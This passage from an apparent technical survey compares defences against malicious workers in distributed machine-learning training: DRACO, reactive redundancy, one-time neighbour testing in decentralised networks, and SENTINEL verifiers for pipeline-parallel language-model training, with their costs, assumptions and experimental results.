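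Another version reduces computation by checking only some rounds. Each worker computes one batch, as in ordinary training, and after receiving the gradients the server decides with probability q to check them. A bad worker therefore has to send its gradient before it can know whether the server will check it. The table shows the computation required for the same 15 workers, two of them bad, with q = 0.1.

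| Method | Batch gradients per round |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 15 |
| DRACO | 75 |
| Reactive, checking every round | 45, or up to 75 in a round with a fault |
| Reactive, checking one round in ten | 18 on average, or 21 if every check finds a fault |

Gupta and Vaidya measure efficiency as the share of computed gradients that the server uses, and their formula gives an expected value of at least 92% here. But the formula averages the shares from each round, which gives too little weight to the few rounds that compute the most gradients. Over a whole run, the server uses 83% of all gradients if no check finds a fault and 71% if every check does. Once the server has caught both bad workers, it can stop checking, which removes the overhead.

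A worker that cheats in every round has a 1% chance of going undetected for 44 rounds. If it cheats in only one round in ten, it has the same chance of going undetected for 459 rounds. Until the worker is caught, the server uses its false gradients, and it never undoes the damage. Gupta and Vaidya argue that this is harmless in the long run because SGD converges from any starting point. This is reasonable for convex problems, but in an attack that Allen-Zhu and colleagues built against ByzantineSGD, a short burst of bad gradients permanently ruined a neural network. Gupta and Vaidya also propose raising q when the loss is high, which would at least make the server check more often after such an attack.

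Neither DRACO nor reactive redundancy suits private data, because several workers must process the same samples. A hospital, for example, would have to send its patients' records to at least b other participants, some of which may be malicious. Both methods are better suited to a data centre or a volunteer project, where the operator owns the data and distributes it to the workers. The workers' software and hardware must also produce identical results, because a rounding difference would look like a fault.

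### Testing neighbours in a network without a server

In a network without a server, each machine keeps its own copy of the model, takes gradient steps and averages its parameters with those of its neighbours. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has each machine test its neighbours once and cut its links to those it identifies as Byzantine.

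Training starts with an existing robust method, which brings the honest machines' models close together. Every machine then splits a reserved set of samples into two halves and sends its neighbours one gradient for each half, g⁽¹⁾ and g⁽²⁾. The receiving machine computes a robust average ĝ of its neighbours' first gradients and gives each neighbour the score

S = ⟨g⁽¹⁾ − ĝ, g⁽²⁾ − ĝ⟩,

or a version of this that rescales or projects the vectors. For an honest neighbour the two differences are independent noise, so the score is about equally likely to be positive or negative. If a neighbour's data are corrupted, both differences contain the same bias and the score is usually large and positive.

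The negative scores show how large honest scores get by chance. Suppose eight honest neighbours score −2.1, −0.9, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2, and five Byzantine ones score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The machine looks for the lowest threshold r at which the number of scores below −r is at most 20% of the number above r. Just above r = 0.9, one score lies below −r and six lie above r, a ratio of 17%. The machine therefore cuts its links to the five Byzantine neighbours and the honest one that scored 1.2.

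This procedure controls the share of flagged machines that are honest, which is one in six here, but it doesn't directly control the share of honest machines that get flagged, which is one in eight. The method needs no formula for the noise distribution, and it works with many parameters because each score is a single number.

A few false alarms do little harm as long as the honest machines remain connected to each other. However, a machine may drop a neighbour that still accepts its messages. Some machines would then influence the common model more than others, so each machine rescales its gradient steps to compensate.

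If the test removes every Byzantine neighbour, ordinary decentralised SGD can continue on the remaining network. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient norm then falls at the usual rate of 1/√(hT) for h honest machines, without the error that robust aggregation of fresh gradients leaves behind. (When there is a server and workers hold equal data, worker momentum removes that error too.) The proof rests on several assumptions:

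- Fewer than half of the machines are Byzantine, and the honest ones form a connected network.
- All honest machines draw from the same data distribution, and their gradients have slightly more than a finite variance.
- Each Byzantine machine draws its data from some other distribution, and the resulting bias is large compared with the noise in a gradient on half of the reserved samples.

The last assumption makes the attacker much weaker than a Byzantine worker, which can send any vector. A Byzantine attacker could behave honestly during the single test and attack later. It could also send two vectors on opposite sides of the average, which would give it a large negative score. If the neighbour that scored 5 in the example did this and scored −10 instead, the ratio would stay above 20% at every useful threshold, and the machine running the test wouldn't flag any neighbour.

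The test worked well against attackers that didn't try to fool it. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 150 machines, 30 of them Byzantine, and combined the test with three robust methods against three attacks. The honest machines found all their Byzantine neighbours in at least 99.3% of cases. Accuracy on MNIST was 96.9% to 97.6% with the test and 10.9% to 97.3% with the robust methods alone. The share of honest machines among those flagged exceeded the 20% target in five of the 18 combinations and reached 39.9% in one. In experiments with artificial data, the test became less reliable once 30% of the machines were Byzantine, possibly because some honest machines then had mostly Byzantine neighbours.

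### SENTINEL, for workers that hold different parts of a model

Large language models often don't fit on one worker, so pipeline-parallel training splits the layers into stages and gives each stage to several workers. A worker takes the previous stage's outputs, called activations, runs them through its own layers and passes the result to the next stage. Gradients with respect to these activations then travel back through the stages.

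Gradients from different stages belong to different layers, so a server can't compare all workers with one another. A false activation also corrupts the output of every later stage, which can make honest workers look malicious. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) place trusted verifier nodes between the stages to catch false signals before they spread. They reject random checks because some attacks ruin training within a few steps, and they reject full duplication because it would greatly reduce throughput.

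Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations that the workers at one stage send, and another of the gradients. It compares every new signal with the corresponding average using four distances, such as the mean absolute difference and the fraction of entries with the opposite sign. The verifier records a violation if any of the four is unusually far from the median of recent valid distances. It bans a worker after five violations, or at once if a deviation is 100 times the threshold. It cancels one violation after 100 clean steps. If it catches a false signal, it alerts the verifiers of later stages so that they don't penalize the workers there.

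SENTINEL depends on its running average. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared signals with the current average instead, only 23% of the banned workers were malicious and training failed. But SENTINEL gets its first averages and thresholds from a warm-up with only honest workers, which lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 training steps. It also assumes that honest workers run the first and last stages and that fewer than half of the workers at any stage are malicious.

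In the main experiment, 128 workers trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and two of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious. SENTINEL caught every attacker in 11 of 12 tests with false activations and 92% of attackers in the other. Most bans came within seven steps. With false gradients, SENTINEL missed every attacker in four of 12 tests, in which the attackers reversed the whole gradient or flipped the signs of some entries.

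Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too weak to detect do little damage. The worst of these four raised the final loss from 3.82 to 3.99, so the model gave the correct next token about 16% less probability on average. An operator would notice this decline, though it is far from a collapse.

Another experiment used a model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 64 workers in eight stages. Three of the eight workers (37.5%) at each attacked stage were malicious, and a quarter of the attackers were active at a time. All four attacks changed activations.

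| Attack | Attackers caught | Share of banned workers that were malicious | Steps until the ban | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 100% | 100% | 4.3 | 3.723 |
| Noise hidden within the normal spread | 100% | 100% | 4.3 | 3.727 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 37.5% | 67 | 3.774 |
| Added random noise | 0% | 0% | never | 3.738 |

SENTINEL did worse against old activations than the first column suggests. If it banned all the attackers and they made up only 37.5% of the workers it banned, it banned as many workers as the attacked stages contained. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge the false alarms and say they didn't tune the settings for this model. SENTINEL caught none of the workers that added noise, but the noise did little harm.

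Fixing the malicious share of each stage at three in eight also made the test easier than it would be in an open network. If 24 of 64 workers were malicious and the operator assigned them to stages at random, a given stage would have at least four malicious workers about a third of the time, which would violate SENTINEL's assumption of an honest majority. Larger stages reduce this risk. But even with 16 stages of 16 workers, the bound that Dolatabadi and colleagues prove guarantees an honest majority in every stage with 99% probability only if at most five of the 256 workers are malicious.

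SENTINEL doesn't protect the step in which workers at the same stage average the gradients of their shared parameters. These workers compute comparable vectors, so an operator can use a robust aggregation rule for that step. With Krum or Bulyan in place of the average, the 0.6-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 3.87 or 3.88 under mixed attacks, compared with 3.83 for SENTINEL with plain averaging.
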